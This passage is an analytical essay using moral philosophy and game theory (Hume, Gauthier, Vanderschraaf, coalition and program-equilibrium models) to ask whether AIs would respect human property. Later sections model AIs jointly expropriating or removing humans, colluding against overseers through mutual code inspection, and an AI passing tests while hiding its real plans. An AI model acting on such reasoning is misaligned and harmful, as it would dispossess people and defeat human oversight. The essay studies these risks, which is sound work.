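Moral philosophers have long asked whether the strong have any reason to respect the property of the weak. The question is hardest for the theory of justice as mutual advantage, which holds that the rules of justice are those self-interested people would accept because each does better when everyone follows them. The theory easily explains why two farmers of similar strength leave each other's barns alone, but it has more trouble explaining why they would respect the property of a neighbour who can neither help nor hurt them.

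### Hume's weak creatures

Hume, who traced property to a convention that serves everyone's interest, saw this difficulty. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a rational species living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel its resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing against the will of their "arbitrary lords". Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, connects the passage with a rough equality of power, which Hume seems to have thought justice required.

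Hume's creatures understand their situation. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their low rank. Their labour may be useful, but their masters can command it without paying. Being able to talk would have given Grace's ants something to sell, but Hume's creatures could talk and work and still own nothing, because nobody needs their consent.

Hume did not think humanity was a feeble motive. In a 2021 paper on Hume's theory of justice, the economist Robert Sugden cites Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, which says that a father must care for his children and a rich man must give part of his surplus to the needy. Sugden adds that the law in Hume's time required every British parish to support its destitute from local property taxes. The weak can therefore have a legal claim to support even if they are owed nothing under justice in Hume's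 sense. But these obligations come from sympathy, so they offer little protection to someone living among agents that feel none.

### Gauthier's bargainers

The philosopher David Gauthier developed the best-known modern version of the theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asks what rational people would agree to if each wanted only to do as well as possible for himself.

Suppose Ann can grow 4 sacks of grain alone and Ben can grow 6, but together they can grow 16, a surplus of 6 sacks. Gauthier measures what each bargainer gives up as a fraction of the most that person could have claimed, and recommends the division that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. Ann and Ben could each have claimed the whole surplus, so each gives up half of it. Ann gets 7 sacks and Ben gets 9. If Carl, who cannot work, joins them, they still grow 16 sacks, so he has added no surplus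 and gets no share.

Gauthier accepted this result. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Being able to sign a contract would not help Carl, because he is left out for having nothing to contribute. Eggers explains in *Applied ethics* that the agreement in theories like Gauthier's is purely hypothetical, so these theories exclude nobody merely for being unable to consent.

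But if Carl owns a field, he needs no share of what Ann and Ben grow, as long as they don't take the field. Gauthier seems to offer him some protection, because he limits what people may do before they bargain. Under his proviso, which he adapted from John Locke, nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's. For example, Ben may not seize Ann's 4 sacks and sell them back to her.

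Gauthier defends the proviso with a story about masters who free their slaves in return for a promise to keep serving. Both sides expect to gain, since the masters save the cost of guards and the slaves escape whipping. But once freed, the slaves have no reason to keep a bargain whose terms came from coercion. Anyone who wants willing partners must therefore start bargaining from a position that doesn't depend on force.

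This is a good reason for Ben not to rob Ann, whose help is worth 3 sacks to him. It gives neither of them a reason to spare Carl, since they don't need him as a partner. Gauthier wrote that between unequals one party may gain most by coercing the other, and that his theory would then give that party no reason to refrain. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's summary that Gauthier leaves out people who offer others nothing beyond what those others "can obtain unilaterally". Carl's field may be the best in the valley, but Ann and Ben can obtain it unilaterally by moving the fence. The shareholder in the chip factory is in the same position if AIs can run the factory without her.

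Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who also defends justice as mutual advantage, objects that Gauthier has no right to assume that self-interested bargainers would begin by respecting one another's property. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) quotes the passage. Vanderschraaf counts property rights among the most important things that cooperation produces. If he is right, an owner cannot protect herself by appealing to her title until someone explains why the others would recognise it.

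### The vulnerability objection

The vulnerability objection is that rules made for mutual advantage exclude the weak. Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), contrasts theories that tie a person's rights to what she can contribute with theories that tie them to her needs or capacities. A severely disabled child has rights under the second kind of theory whether or not anyone gains from respecting them. Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), replies to Hume that people normally think justice is especially important where power is very unequal. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that basic entitlements should be founded on human dignity rather than mutual advantage.

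All three conclude that something is wrong with the theory. Gauthier accepted its conclusions and told readers whose moral intuitions they offended to trust theory instead. The objection does not weaken the theory as a forecast of what self-interested agents will do. If Barry and Nussbaum are right that such agents would exclude the weak, and that this would be unjust, the injustice does not make the exclusion less likely.

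Some defenders of the theory reply that the vulnerable do contribute, perhaps by making society more trusting or by loving those who look after them. Eriksson doubts that the extra trust would be worth the cost of supporting them, and argues against the second idea on the grounds that nobody's survival should depend on being lovable. Sisson and DeNicolo propose that leaving other people in peace counts as a contribution. Eriksson answers that this earns a person only peace in return, which is not enough for someone who cannot work and has no resources.

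Peace would be enough for a rentier, who already has resources and wants others to leave them alone. But others give up more by leaving her alone than by leaving a destitute person alone, because they could have taken her factory. Eriksson's other objection then applies to her as well. Self-interested people will give up no more for someone's restraint than they would lose from the damage that person could do, and a powerless owner could do very little.

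### Vanderschraaf's game

Vanderschraaf gave a more ambitious reply in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011) and developed it in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019). He tried to show that self-interested people could keep a rule of sharing with those who never contribute. Eriksson describes the version in the book.

Members of a community play a game with no fixed end, meeting in random pairs each period. One member of the pair may be a provider, who produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient, who represents someone too young, ill or disabled to act, can do neither, so the provider decides alone. Most members play all three roles at different times, but a few are inactive all their lives.

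Everyone starts out innocent. Providers are supposed to offer half of the good to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. A provider who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one. An inactive recipient cannot punish a greedy provider, but the provider's later partners can.

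The rule works as insurance for ordinary members. They end up with slightly less on average, because some of the halves they give away go to people who never provide anything in return. They can still benefit, because half a good is worth more to someone who has nothing than to someone who already has the other half.

Eriksson reports that a person whose partners are always inactive when he is a provider still gains from universal sharing if he is inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time. This threshold follows if the value of a share is the square root of its size, so that the whole good is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. With universal sharing, he gets 0.71 every period. If providers share only with active recipients, he gets 1 when he is active and 0 when he is not, which averages less than 0.71 once his inactivity passes the threshold.

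The same values can apply to a community of 100 people, 10 of whom are always inactive. Suppose that in each period 50 of the other 90 are providers, 20 are active recipients and 20 are temporarily inactive, and that each provider meets one recipient.

| Whom providers share with | Average value per period for an ordinary member | Average value per period for a permanently inactive member |
|---|---|---|
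| Everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.74 | 0 |
| Active recipients only | 0.65 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0.56 | 0 |

In Vanderschraaf's comparison, universal sharing is better for everyone than either sharing only with active recipients or not sharing at all.

The rule must also deter cheats. A provider who keeps the whole good gains about 0.29 at once and is guilty from then on. He gets nothing as a recipient, and as a provider he gets something only when his partner is inactive and cannot reject his offer. His average payoff falls from 0.71 to 0.33. He does at least as well by keeping the rule if each period has at least a 44 per cent chance of being followed by another.

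Providers gain by carrying out their part of the punishment, since a provider who gives a guilty partner nothing keeps the whole good. But an active recipient who rejects a generous offer from a guilty provider loses half a good, and the rule as Eriksson describes it does not make her guilty if she accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes this kind of loss as a general puzzle about norms, because some people must be willing to bear it to carry out punishment that benefits others. In the community of 100, sharing could survive even if recipients accepted whatever guilty providers offered. A guilty member would then average at most 0.56, and honesty would still be the better choice if the chance of another period were at least 66 per cent.

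### Why contributors might still exclude the weak

Ordinary members do best in the second row of the table, where they share with one another, including anyone who is temporarily inactive, and give nothing to the 10 people who will never be providers. The community produces just as much and divides the output among fewer people. This is a problem for Vanderschraaf, and Eriksson makes it her main criticism. An ordinary member's own risk of illness gives him a reason to protect the ill, but no reason to protect people who were born unable to contribute.

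This narrower rule is also stable. It requires changing only the definition of guilt, so that a provider who meets a permanently inactive person may keep everything. A provider who shares with that person anyway loses 0.29, and nobody rewards him. The narrower rule is slightly easier to enforce, because ordinary members have more to lose by being cast out. It deters cheating among them if the chance of another period is at least 42 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for universal sharing.

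So both rules are equilibria, as the folk theorem allows, and showing that universal sharing is stable doesn't show that people would adopt it. Vanderschraaf claims only that self-interested people *can* agree to share equally. Whether that is enough depends on which version of the vulnerability objection he has to answer. Van Schoelandt distinguishes three: that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. Vanderschraaf's game refutes the claim that protection is impossible. Van Schoelandt concedes that no theory of mutual advantage can guarantee protection, but replies that a guarantee is too much to ask. He leaves the question of probability to further research on what makes inclusion more or less likely. Eriksson (2024), writing in Swedish, concludes that none of the replies to the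 objection solves the problem.

Whether the rules cover people who contribute nothing depends partly on whether contributors can tell who will never contribute. If they cannot, they must share with all inactive people or with none, and sharing with all is better for ordinary members (0.71 against 0.65 in the table). Eriksson thinks permanent and severe disability is usually easy to recognise. AIs would find it even easier to recognise a human, unless the population contained so many mixtures of human and machine that the line became hard to draw, as Grace hopes.

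### How a rule that includes the weak could begin

Sugden uses a simpler game to explain where an inclusive rule might come from. It is based on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers held collections for sick or injured colleagues. In each period, one randomly chosen worker is sick and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers who don't contribute lose their good standing until they contribute again, and workers without good standing get no help if they fall sick. If the game is likely enough to continue, everyone does best to contribute.

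Sugden then adds workers who fall sick as often as the others but can never contribute, and lets them keep their good standing permanently. This rule can also be stable if there are not too many of them. Suppose there are ten workers, and with each contribution the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 2. If all ten can contribute, each gains 0.9 per period on average. If one can never contribute, the other nine gain 0.7 each if they include him and 0.8 if they leave him out. If five can never contribute, the remaining five lose 0.1 each per period and would be better off without any scheme.

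Vanderschraaf takes such results to show that obligations to the vulnerable can be part of a system of mutual advantage. Sugden disagrees, because two self-interested people would never start a scheme like this if only one of them could ever contribute. He suggests that contributors would first set up a scheme for themselves and then extend it to people who cannot contribute. They might do so out of humanity, since it would be cruel to refuse a colleague who cannot contribute through no fault of their own. They might also do so almost without noticing. Hume remarked that a general rule reaches beyond the cases that prompted it, and it is a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can".

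Eriksson suggests a similar explanation for why humans came to feel that they should share with the vulnerable. Over most of human evolution, working out who was permanently disabled and who would recover may not have been worth the effort. On both accounts, something other than a calculation of each person's interest brings the weak under the rule. Self-interest can help to keep them there, because anyone who stops supporting them while others continue loses good standing.

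That protection works only against people who break the rule one at a time. In the community of 100, a provider who stopped sharing with the permanently inactive would become guilty and lose by it. But if all 90 ordinary members together changed the definition of guilt to allow this, each would gain 0.03 per period, as long as nobody feared that the next change would exclude them too.

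## Whether taking from humans would make AIs fear for their own property

The precedent argument, as Assadi puts it, relies on AIs believing that robbing humans would put their own property at risk. Even a slight risk would outweigh a small gain, but the belief has to be stronger when there is more to take, because a large gain may be worth a serious risk.

### How much fear would be enough

Suppose an AI's wealth brings it an income of y a year forever. If it discounts future income at a yearly rate r, the wealth is worth y/r to it today. By joining other AIs in taking human property, it raises its wealth and income by a fraction g. From then on, it faces an added chance q each year of losing everything. This risk lowers the value of an income just as a higher discount rate would, so the larger income is worth (1 + g)y/(r + q). That is more than y/r only if

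q < r × g.

The table sets r at 5 per cent and assumes that AIs divide what they take in proportion to what they already own.

| Humans' share of all wealth | Each AI's gain (g) | Added yearly risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 5% |
| 80% | 400% | 20% |

If humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, an AI does better to leave them alone even if it expects robbing them to add only a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of losing everything it owns. If humans own half, robbing them would double the AI's wealth, and the yearly risk would have to be 5 per cent to deter it. If AIs see no added risk, q is zero and robbing humans is profitable however little they own.

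Humans would therefore be safest from this temptation once they became a minor part of the economy, as Assadi expects them to. The temptation would be greatest at the start, when humans own nearly everything, though AIs would still need human help then.

A patient AI is easier to deter because it cares more about the future income it could lose. With r at 1 per cent instead of 5, a fifth of the risk is enough to deter it. In Thompson's model, patience made an AI more eager to take the dividends of the shareholder in the chip factory, whereas here it makes the AI more careful, but only if q is above zero.

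Caution also makes an AI less willing to take from humans. Suppose humans own half of all wealth and a later robbery would take 90 per cent of what an AI has. An AI that values every unit of wealth equally joins in the taking unless it thinks the chance of that robbery is above 56 per cent. An AI that cares equally about each doubling of its wealth holds back if the chance is above 30 per cent.

The condition fits an AI whose decision settles whether the robbery happens. If a thousand others are going ahead, this AI faces the danger whether or not it takes part, and staying out only loses it a share of what is taken. All the AIs might then join in, even if each wishes nobody had started. Assadi's argument therefore depends on his suggestion that AIs would police one another, because fear alone may not stop an AI that can't prevent the robbery.

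### Lost output

Robbing humans could also hurt AIs that are never robbed themselves, by making others work and invest less. If the robbery permanently lowers an AI's income by a fraction k, the AI loses overall when k is larger than humans' share of all wealth. For example, taking 1 per cent of the world's wealth would leave AIs worse off if it permanently shrank the economy by 2 per cent.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a bargaining model with a similar condition. In its harshest case, the AI needs nothing from humans and doesn't care about them. It will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if it would lose a larger share of its output when bargaining broke down than the share of resources humans need to be better off. If AI has made resources 20 times as productive in human hands, humans need a twentieth of them,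 so the AI must stand to lose more than 5 per cent of its output.

Mohseni assumes that humans become less and less able to inflict such a loss. Sabotage that destroys 10 units removes a tenth of an output of 100 but only a hundredth of an output of 1,000. Mohseni concludes that humans without leverage can rely only on alignment, and that Hanson's idea of a law shared with robots would not protect them.

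But this part of the model treats all AIs as one party, so it leaves out any loss of trust between them. If AIs trusted one another less after robbing humans, they would lose a fraction of everything they produce, and that loss would grow with their output. Humans in Mohseni's model have no way to impose such a loss, but under the precedent argument AIs would suffer it even if humans couldn't sabotage anything. The argument still needs a reason why robbing humans would make AIs trust one another less.

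### A jungle with no precedents

The most obvious threat to an AI's property is a stronger AI. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) studies an economy in which a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and each agent can consume only a limited amount. The economy is in equilibrium when no agent wants anything that a weaker agent holds or that nobody has claimed.

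Under standard assumptions there is only one such outcome. The strongest agent takes what it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. Suppose there are 100 units of land, and the strongest AI can use 60 and the next 30. Humans, who come last, keep the remaining 10, or nothing if the second AI finds a use for 10 more.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that without limits on consumption, the strongest agent would take everything. They defend the limits for basic needs but concede that people's desire for wealth may be unlimited. Houba, Luttens and Weikard later showed in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (2017) that slightly weaker assumptions allow other outcomes too.

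The jungle is efficient, in the sense that no other division of the goods would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Rubinstein uses this result to tease fellow economists, who often praise markets for the same property. In the basic model, though, the goods already exist, so nobody can respond to robbery by producing less. Using force also uses up no resources, and weak agents cannot combine against a strong one. The model therefore leaves out most of what Assadi expects to restrain AIs.

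They also make precedent irrelevant. The strongest AI takes whatever it wants from the second-strongest, however the second-strongest has treated humans. The second-strongest may constantly fear for its property, but robbing humans doesn't add to that fear, so q is zero.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans finds one way fear could restrain an AI even in the jungle. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is stronger than every human and can always turn more resources into paperclips, it takes everything. An AI that could use only metal would leave other resources alone, but it might learn to make paperclips from them too.

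Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialised AIs, and that it can gain power only by building one whose goal is power. That specialist would be stronger than its maker and would take the maker's resources. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches the specialist on. It stays weak and trades for its materials.

Gans accepts that the result disappears if an AI can make itself stronger without changing its goals, and leaves open whether an AI can do this. Thompson studies the harder case of an AI strong enough to control any other AI it creates. Gans's argument would also do little to protect the shareholder in the chip factory once AIs stronger than humans existed. A cautious AI might refuse to build such an AI, but a less cautious AI or a human company could build it instead.

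### When AIs need a majority

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models who ends up ruling where no institution can enforce political promises. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and weak parties can combine. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else, and the survivors divide all resources in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop there, so the survivors may turn on one another in the same way.

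A group is secure if it contains no smaller secure group that holds more than half of its power. A single party counts as secure. Of the secure groups that hold a majority of the power at the start, the one with the least total power rules, because each survivor gets more when its partners are less powerful.

Suppose two AIs have power 4 and 5, and humans have power 2. The total is 11, so a group needs more than 5.5 to remove the others. The AIs have 9 between them and could remove the humans. But the AI with power 5 would then hold more than half of the remaining 9 and could remove the other AI. The AI with power 4 expects this and refuses to take part. Humans could form a majority with either AI, but that AI would then be strong enough to remove them, so they refuse as well. No party has a majority alone, so everyone stays.

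In another example, three AIs have power 3, 4 and 5, and the humans have 0.1 in total. A group needs more than 6.05 to remove the others, so the AIs, with 12, can remove the humans. Once the humans are gone, no AI has a majority alone. Any two AIs could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker won't agree. The three AIs are therefore secure.

The full rule also requires checking groups that include the humans. If the humans join two of the AIs, the stronger AI has more than half of the group's power (4 out of 7.1, 5 out of 8.1 or 5 out of 9.1), so none of these groups is secure. The three AIs are the only secure group with a majority, and they drop the humans.

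The outcome depends on how much power humans have as well as on the number of AIs.

| | Humans have power 0.1 | Humans have power 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs have power 4 and 5 | The stronger AI removes everyone else | Everyone stays |
| AIs have power 3, 4 and 5 | The three AIs remove the humans | The humans and the two weaker AIs remove the strongest AI |

If humans have power 2, they can be valuable allies. Humans and the two weaker AIs have a combined power of 9, no member has more than half of it, and no two of them would form a stable pair. The two weaker AIs prefer this group to one containing the strongest AI because they get a larger share.

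But humans with almost no power never survive in this model, however many AIs there are, unless some of the AIs' powers are exactly tied. Some group of AIs would be secure without humans, and it keeps its majority and its security when humans with almost no power are present. People who cannot work are therefore protected in the model if they can still tip a contest between AIs, perhaps because they control weapons or power stations, but not if they have only legal title to their property.

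A later paper by the same economists, *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012), does support the general idea behind the precedent argument. In the paper, groups often resist an improvement because it would set off further changes. The AI with power 4 has this reason to spare humans with power 2, but the three AIs do not, because removing the humans would set off no further changes.

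Fixed power is a strong assumption, since stolen land and factories would make their new owners stronger. Suppose the three AIs have power 3, 4 and 5, and human property would add 3 to their combined power. If the strongest AI took all of it, it would have 8 out of 15 and could remove the others, so the weaker two have good reason to block such a robbery. But if the AIs divided the property in proportion to their power, they would have 3.75, 5 and 6.25, and their relative power would not change.

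*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs with legal rights would help humans suppress any superintelligent AI that attempted a takeover, because such an AI would threaten them all. That is plausible for an AI trying to get 8 out of 15. But an agreement to take only from humans and give every AI a share would not threaten the other AIs.

### Fear of becoming obsolete

An AI with power 3 today might have power 0.1 in ten years. Assadi's answer to Filan is that AIs that expect to become useless should want useless owners to be safe. But if power alone decides what happens, stronger AIs will stop respecting an obsolete AI's property, however it treated humans. The prospect of obsolescence can protect humans only if sparing them now makes later AIs more likely to spare obsolete AIs.

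Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of becoming obsolete each year, under a rule that obsolete owners lose everything. With r at 5 per cent, its wealth is worth a third of what it would be worth if it were safe. If humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, the AI does better to protect them if it thinks there is at least a 1.5 per cent chance that robbing them would lead to this rule. If humans own half, that chance has to be at least 75 per cent.

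The first figure is low enough to favour Assadi if AIs have any real doubt about whether their own property would be safe. But a rule that protected every AI for life and left humans out would remove most of that doubt.

Assadi also suggested that AIs might want to retire while they were still useful, to enjoy their savings. Filan thought that people building an AI to do work would prefer that it not want to stop. Assadi replied that it might work harder if it had a retirement to look forward to, though he did not want his argument to depend on this. AIs that wanted to retire would care more about the safety of retired AIs, but a rule that protected only AIs would be enough for them.

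A norm that each generation of AIs spares the one before it can also fail if everyone knows which generation will be last. Suppose the last and best generation is D. D has no successor to fear, so it robs C. C expects to lose its property whatever it does, so it gains nothing by sparing B. By the same reasoning, B has no reason to spare A, and A has no reason to spare humans. The norm can survive if no generation knows that it is the last, just as two traders can stay honest if they never know which meeting will be their last.

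### A refusal to work

The other reason Assadi gives for the strongest AIs to fear robbing humans is that weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay in response. Suppose the strongest AIs earn 60 a year and the weaker AIs who work for them earn 40. If the strongest take human property that brings in 1 a year, a 2.5 per cent rise in the weaker AIs' pay would cancel the gain. If the property brings in 100 a year, the rise would have to be 250 per cent.

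When humans own little, then, robbing them could be a bad deal for the strongest AIs even if their workers, the weaker AIs, are only slightly afraid of being robbed next. But the weaker AIs must be willing to carry out their threat to stop working. Once the strongest AIs have taken the property, a weaker AI that strikes loses its wages without helping the humans, so each would prefer that the others strike. A threat made in advance could still work if weaker AIs also punished strikebreakers, but they would need a strong reason to do this for humans.

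If the strongest AIs robbed humans, weaker AIs might fear for their own wages and savings. That fear would give them a reason to ask for higher pay, which each could do without organising with the others. But if they were sure that the robbery would stop at humans, they would have no reason to ask for more. The strongest AIs could also give them part of the proceeds.

### Not knowing where the taking will stop

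Both obsolescence and strikes therefore protect humans only if AIs doubt that the taking would stop at humans. The coalition model gives them some reason to doubt it. When all parties have roughly equal power, only groups of certain sizes, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15, are secure under majority rule. Seven AIs could live together safely, but a group of eight would remove one member, and a group of six would remove three. An AI might not know whether its group was a secure size, especially if it was unclear whether two closely related systems counted as one party or two.

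But this sort of doubt does not help humans, because the break-even condition includes only the danger that robbing humans *adds*. If a group of six AIs is about to shrink to three, it will do so whether or not humans with almost no power are still around, so an AI that already fears its rivals gets no safer by sparing humans.

Fear for their own property would deter AIs from robbing humans only if they were unsure which rule would replace the old one. After a robbery, the new rule might protect all AIs, all useful AIs, or anyone who belongs to a large enough coalition. The mixtures of human and machine that Grace hopes for would make these rules harder to tell apart.

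AIs planning to rob humans would want to remove this uncertainty, because it frightens the partners they need. They could pass a statute listing every protected owner by name. The three AIs with power 3, 4 and 5 would not need a promise that the list would stay intact. Although a legislature that has removed humans can remove others later, no majority among these three could gain by doing so. A list would be less reassuring where power was shifting quickly, since an AI that was safe this year might not be safe next year.

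### Setting an example to stronger agents

An AI might also spare humans because it hopes that stronger agents will spare it. This could work by ordinary cause and effect, if a stronger AI later looked at how the weaker one had treated humans and treated it the same way. The stronger AI would need a reason to do so, such as caring about fairness or hoping that an even stronger agent would judge it by the same standard.

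Suppose an AI sees a 20 per cent chance that it will one day be at the mercy of a stronger agent. If humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, the AI gains from sparing them if doing so raises its own chance of mercy by more than 5 percentage points. It cannot gain from sparing them if they own half, because even certain mercy would remove only a 20 per cent risk. Filan's example of people who eat pigs also suggests that agents may ignore the risk of meeting a stronger agent.

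In another version, the stronger agent never observes the weaker one. Acausal coordination means cooperating with an agent you cannot communicate with by working out how it reasons. Filan's example is two agents in different galaxies, each able to do something the other would value. Each concludes that the other will do its part if and only if it does its own, so both do. Similarly, an AI might treat its own choice about how to treat humans as evidence of how stronger agents that think like it will treat it.

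Assadi accepts that this can work when one agent knows enough about the other to simulate it, but not when the agents know nothing about each other. For every powerful stranger that might reward kindness to the weak, he argues, one can always imagine another that would punish it. He compares such reasoning to Roko's basilisk, an imaginary future AI that tortures people who did not help create it, and thinks the basilisk proves that the reasoning leads to absurd results.

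Filan thought this went too far. He cited an argument he had discussed with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, that many civilisations elsewhere probably arose through something like biological evolution, which tells us a little about how they think. Some of them will reason about distant strangers as we do, and civilisations that want to punish cooperation seem less likely to evolve. Assadi thought this constraint was too weak to support any bargain. Acausal reasoning therefore adds little support to his case for AI property rights, except where AIs can simulate one another.

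Even an AI that accepted the reasoning would have to decide which general policy its choice was an example of. If it robs humans and spares weaker AIs, a stronger agent that thinks the same way might rob everyone weaker than itself, or might rob humans and spare AIs. Only an AI that expects the stronger agent to rob everyone weaker has a reason to leave the shareholder in the chip factory her shares.

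## Whether AIs could trust one another without a rule that covers humans

A robbery frightens bystanders because they have to guess what the robber will do next. If AIs could check one another's intentions directly, they could take human property without making any AI wonder whether its own property would be taken next.

Even imperfect inspection could change whether an AI robs humans. In the earlier break-even table, if humans own a tenth of all wealth, an AI leaves them alone when robbing them would add more than a 0.6 per cent chance each year of losing everything. If the added risk were 1 per cent, and inspection let the AI avoid nine in ten of the partners who would later turn on it, the added risk would fall to 0.1 per cent and the robbery would be worth it. If humans owned only 1 per cent of all wealth, even a 0.1 per cent risk would deter the AI, because the break-even risk would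 then be 0.05 per cent.

Inspection reassures an AI only if the minds it inspects are harmless to it. If a strong AI followed a rule of robbing anyone too weak to resist, weaker AIs that could read its mind would learn that they were in danger. They would then have more reason to defend a rule that protected everyone.

### Inspection, enforcers and merging

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could establish trust by inspecting one another's minds. If the minds were too hard to read, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests. They admit that redesign may sound like a lot of trouble, but think it would be worthwhile, because agents that can guarantee they will keep a deal can make many deals that would otherwise be too risky.

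A reliable enforcer would also remove one protection humans have in the coalition model, where some AIs spare humans only because their partners cannot make binding promises.

AIs that merged into a single agent would need no property norm among themselves. In conversation with Filan, Assadi called this idea stupid. Engineers can average the internal numbers of two models of the same size, but Assadi knew of nobody who did so. Filan mentioned research on a somewhat cleverer method, though he agreed that it was not widely used. Two AIs could instead build a new AI that pursued a mixture of their goals, but they would still have to agree on the mixture. The AI more likely to win a fight would want more weight for its own goals, so each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength.

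### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a precise game-theoretic model of mutual inspection. Each player submits a program to a computer instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

The two traders with closed crates would both cheat and earn nothing if they met only once. Suppose instead that each hands in a program that delivers if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise cheats. The texts match, so both deliver and earn 3, without needing a second meeting, a court or a reputation. If one trader hands in a different program, the other's program cheats, and the trader who switched earns at most 0. Neither gains by switching, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

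Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem for a single meeting. Programs of this kind can sustain in one round what patient players could sustain by meeting repeatedly. That still includes robbing the old man who neither trades nor fights. Suppose his goods are worth 4 and two traders get 2 each if both take them.

| Program that both traders hand in | Each trader earns | A trader who switches earns at most | The old man keeps |
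|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to a copy and spare the old man; otherwise cheat and take his goods | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Deliver to a copy and take half of the old man's goods; otherwise cheat and take his goods | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Both programs are equilibria, but the traders earn more from the second. Under the precedent argument, each trader would hold back because it feared that a partner who robs the old man might rob it next. Here each program has read the other and found that it delivers to a copy of itself, so neither trader has reason to fear that the other will rob it.

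The result depends on the computer running the same programs the players handed in. If an AI could rewrite itself after its partners inspected it, they would have learned very little about how it would behave next year.

### Programs that are not identical

Comparing texts is a fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes the copy-matching program defect. The test could work between copies of one AI model, but not between AIs from different companies.

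*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses proofs instead of comparing the programs' texts. Its programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if their texts differ, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. But Glass (2026) writes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that such proofs are hopeless in practice for an arbitrary program written by someone who may want to deceive.

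A third method is to run the other program and see what it does. This can go on forever if each program simulates the other simulating it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a solution in which the program cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise copies what the other does in the simulation. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs lasts 20 steps on average. It always ends with one program cooperating, so all the others in the chain cooperate too. A program that always cheats would get a full crate from such a program in only 5 per cent of meetings.

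*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this method works against programs that are hard to interpret, since nobody has to understand a program to run it. An AI could therefore test a neural network it cannot read. It would still need to know that the network it tested was the one it would later deal with, and that the network could not tell a test from a real interaction.

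### What an inspection might miss

Assadi doubts that inspection would help AIs much, because neural networks are so hard to interpret. He thinks they resemble brains more than software that engineers can formally verify. He is not even sure that sharing their internal numbers would give AIs an advantage over humans, whose brains can be scanned too. Filan thinks it would, because engineers can record everything an AI learned from and look at all its artificial neurons. Both agree that people already understand AIs better than neuroscientists understand the human brain.

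Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate. They had eight programs play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and varied two things: transparency, or how much each program could learn about its opponent's identity, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and how sure a program had to be that it faced a suitable partner before it would cooperate. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure and received information about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be only 50 per cent sure, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the information was about their code. Only programs that had to be certain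 needed complete transparency.

Opacity may therefore protect humans less than Assadi suggests, since AIs might come to trust one another after only partly inspecting each other. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to model AIs colluding against the people who oversee them, and an agreement to rob humans would be the same sort of collusion.

But Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that supports Assadi. If each player can change what it does without changing what the other sees, reading programs makes no difference, and both sides defect in the prisoner's dilemma. An AI that has behaved well in a thousand tests might still cheat in a situation that nobody tested. Whether information about an AI can support trust depends less on how much there is than on whether the AI can fake it or hide its real plans from every inspector. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between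 their toy programs and large neural networks.

Assadi's other obstacles are that rational agents have things to hide and cannot bind their future selves, and reading minds would not remove these either. An AI could open its mind to prove that it had no plans to use a secret weapon, but its rivals would then know how to defend against the weapon. An AI that intends to keep a bargain today may want something else after its next upgrade.

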